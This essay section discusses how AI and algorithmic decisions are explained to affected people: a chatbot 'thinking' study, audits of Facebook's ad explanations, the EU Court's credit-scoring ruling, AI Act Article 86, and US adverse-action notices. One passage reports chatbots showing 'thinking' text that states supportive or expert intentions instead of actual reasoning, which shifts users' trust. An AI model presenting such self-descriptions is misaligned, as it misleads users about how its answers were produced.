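Interview and survey answers can help developers decide which questions to address first, but they don't show that people would understand the explanations they asked for or use them well. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, people making decisions preferred one kind of explanation but caught more of the AI's mistakes with another.

Being interviewed can also make people want explanations they didn't want before. Three Merlin users became more curious about the app's AI while talking to the researchers, who concluded that these users probably hadn't been very curious beforehand. In other cases, people don't ask for information that would help them. A borrower who is refused a loan will probably ask how to get approved, but may never ask which records the lender used, even if one of them is wrong and correcting it would solve the problem.

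### Explanations that nobody asked for

Some chat assistants now display "thinking" before they answer, which can look like a self-explanation. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) note in *Watching AI Think* that commercial chatbots increasingly use this text to state their intentions, such as being supportive and non-judgemental, instead of showing their reasoning.

The researchers tested the effect of such statements on people who asked a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Two groups saw a statement for five seconds before each reply. The statement was about giving emotional support in one group and about relying on expert knowledge in the other. A third group saw no statement. The researchers used the same prompting to generate the advice for all three groups.

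People thought the chatbot was warmer and more caring when it displayed the emotional statements, and more competent and trustworthy when it displayed the ones about expertise. They described it as unengaging when it showed no thinking. The statements contained no information about how the chatbot had arrived at its advice, but they still affected how much people trusted it. Cox and colleagues set out to measure these impressions, not whether people understood the chatbot better.

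### Why Facebook showed someone an advertisement

Facebook was explaining decisions to ordinary users before chat assistants became common. A button labelled "Why am I seeing this?" explained why a person was seeing an advertisement, and a separate page listed attributes Facebook had inferred about them. Facebook introduced both in 2017, according to Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, a summary of research by Andreou and colleagues.

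Andreou and colleagues (2018) audited these explanations by running their own advertisements. They knew which targeting attributes they had chosen for each advertisement, so they could compare those attributes with Facebook's explanation. Experimenters who plant a cause of a model's behavior can check the model's explanations in the same way.

The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. They appeared to show only the most common of the attributes an advertiser had chosen, which could hide the most important one. For example, an advertiser that wanted to reach people in financial trouble could also require an interest in football. Facebook would then probably tell those people only that the advertiser was looking for football fans. That would be true, but anyone who assumed that Facebook had given the most important reason would be misled about why they saw the ad.

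Facebook later said it was improving its explanations. Oana Goga, one of the auditors, replied in *Facebook's 'transparency' efforts hide key reasons for showing ads* that they were still obscure and misleading.

The task has since become harder. Meta, Facebook's parent company, now relies more on AI to choose who sees an advertisement, partly because privacy rules and Apple's limits on tracking restricted the older methods. An advertiser may specify very little and leave the rest to a model. A complete list of the advertiser's choices would then not explain why the model picked a particular person, which is usually what that person wants to know.

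### A refused phone contract

The law gives some people a right to an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal was puzzling.

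SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company had automatically assessed a woman's credit but hadn't given her "meaningful information about the logic involved". A later stage of the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that an explanation must enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it.

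To meet this standard, a company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used. It doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains. If the company believes the information includes a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

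The Court also thought that an explanation in the form of a complex formula would not be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a company might instead tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

This is a sensible standard, and closer to a comprehension test than most of the ratings that researchers collect. But a counterfactual may help someone get approved next time more than it helps them challenge a refusal. Most of the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed assumed that the inputs a counterfactual changed had mattered most, and a customer who assumed the same might dispute the wrong record. The Court's other requirement, that people can understand which data the company used, matters more for a challenge because it gives them a chance to notice an error.

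### Article 86 and the delayed AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply when no human is meaningfully involved. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. If a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask the organisation using it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes.

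It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an anonymous guide for companies. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. But *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns companies not to assume that every deadline has moved.

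On a literal reading, the right to an explanation began in August 2026. A lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027, because the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A refused applicant in the EU can rely on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling in the meantime, but only if the decision was automated.

### American notices of refusal

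The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in Circular 2022-03 that this requirement still applied when lenders used complex algorithms. In Circular 2023-03, it warned such lenders not to pick a reason from its sample form if that reason wasn't the real one.

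Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) includes the 2023 one among the 67 documents withdrawn together. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the Bureau said that the withdrawals were not necessarily final but that nobody should enforce or rely on the guidance for now.

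Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the law it interpreted, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. But they have less official direction on what to do when a neural network makes those reasons hard to identify.

A typical notice lists a few factors, much like a table of attributions without the numbers. It may be even less informative, because the official commentary on the regulation has long allowed a lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant can probably guess that the period was too short, but "number of loans" would be much harder to interpret, because the lender might think the applicant had too many or too few.

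### Whether recipients understand

None of the interviews, audits and legal sources in this section measured whether people understood an explanation they had received about themselves. The Facebook audit compared explanations with the actual targeting, so it tested whether they were faithful and complete. The European and American rules require companies to explain their decisions, but not to test the explanations on the people who will receive them.

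The closest evidence comes from Xuan and colleagues, whose participants often drew conclusions that an explanation of a credit decision didn't support. But they were reading about an invented applicant and had nothing at stake. A person who has just been refused credit might read more carefully, or be too upset to take much in.

If a dispute like CK's returns to court, a judge has to decide whether the company's explanation is intelligible. The judge will presumably read it, perhaps with advice from an expert. The decision would then rest on the perceived understanding of someone whose job is to read difficult documents.
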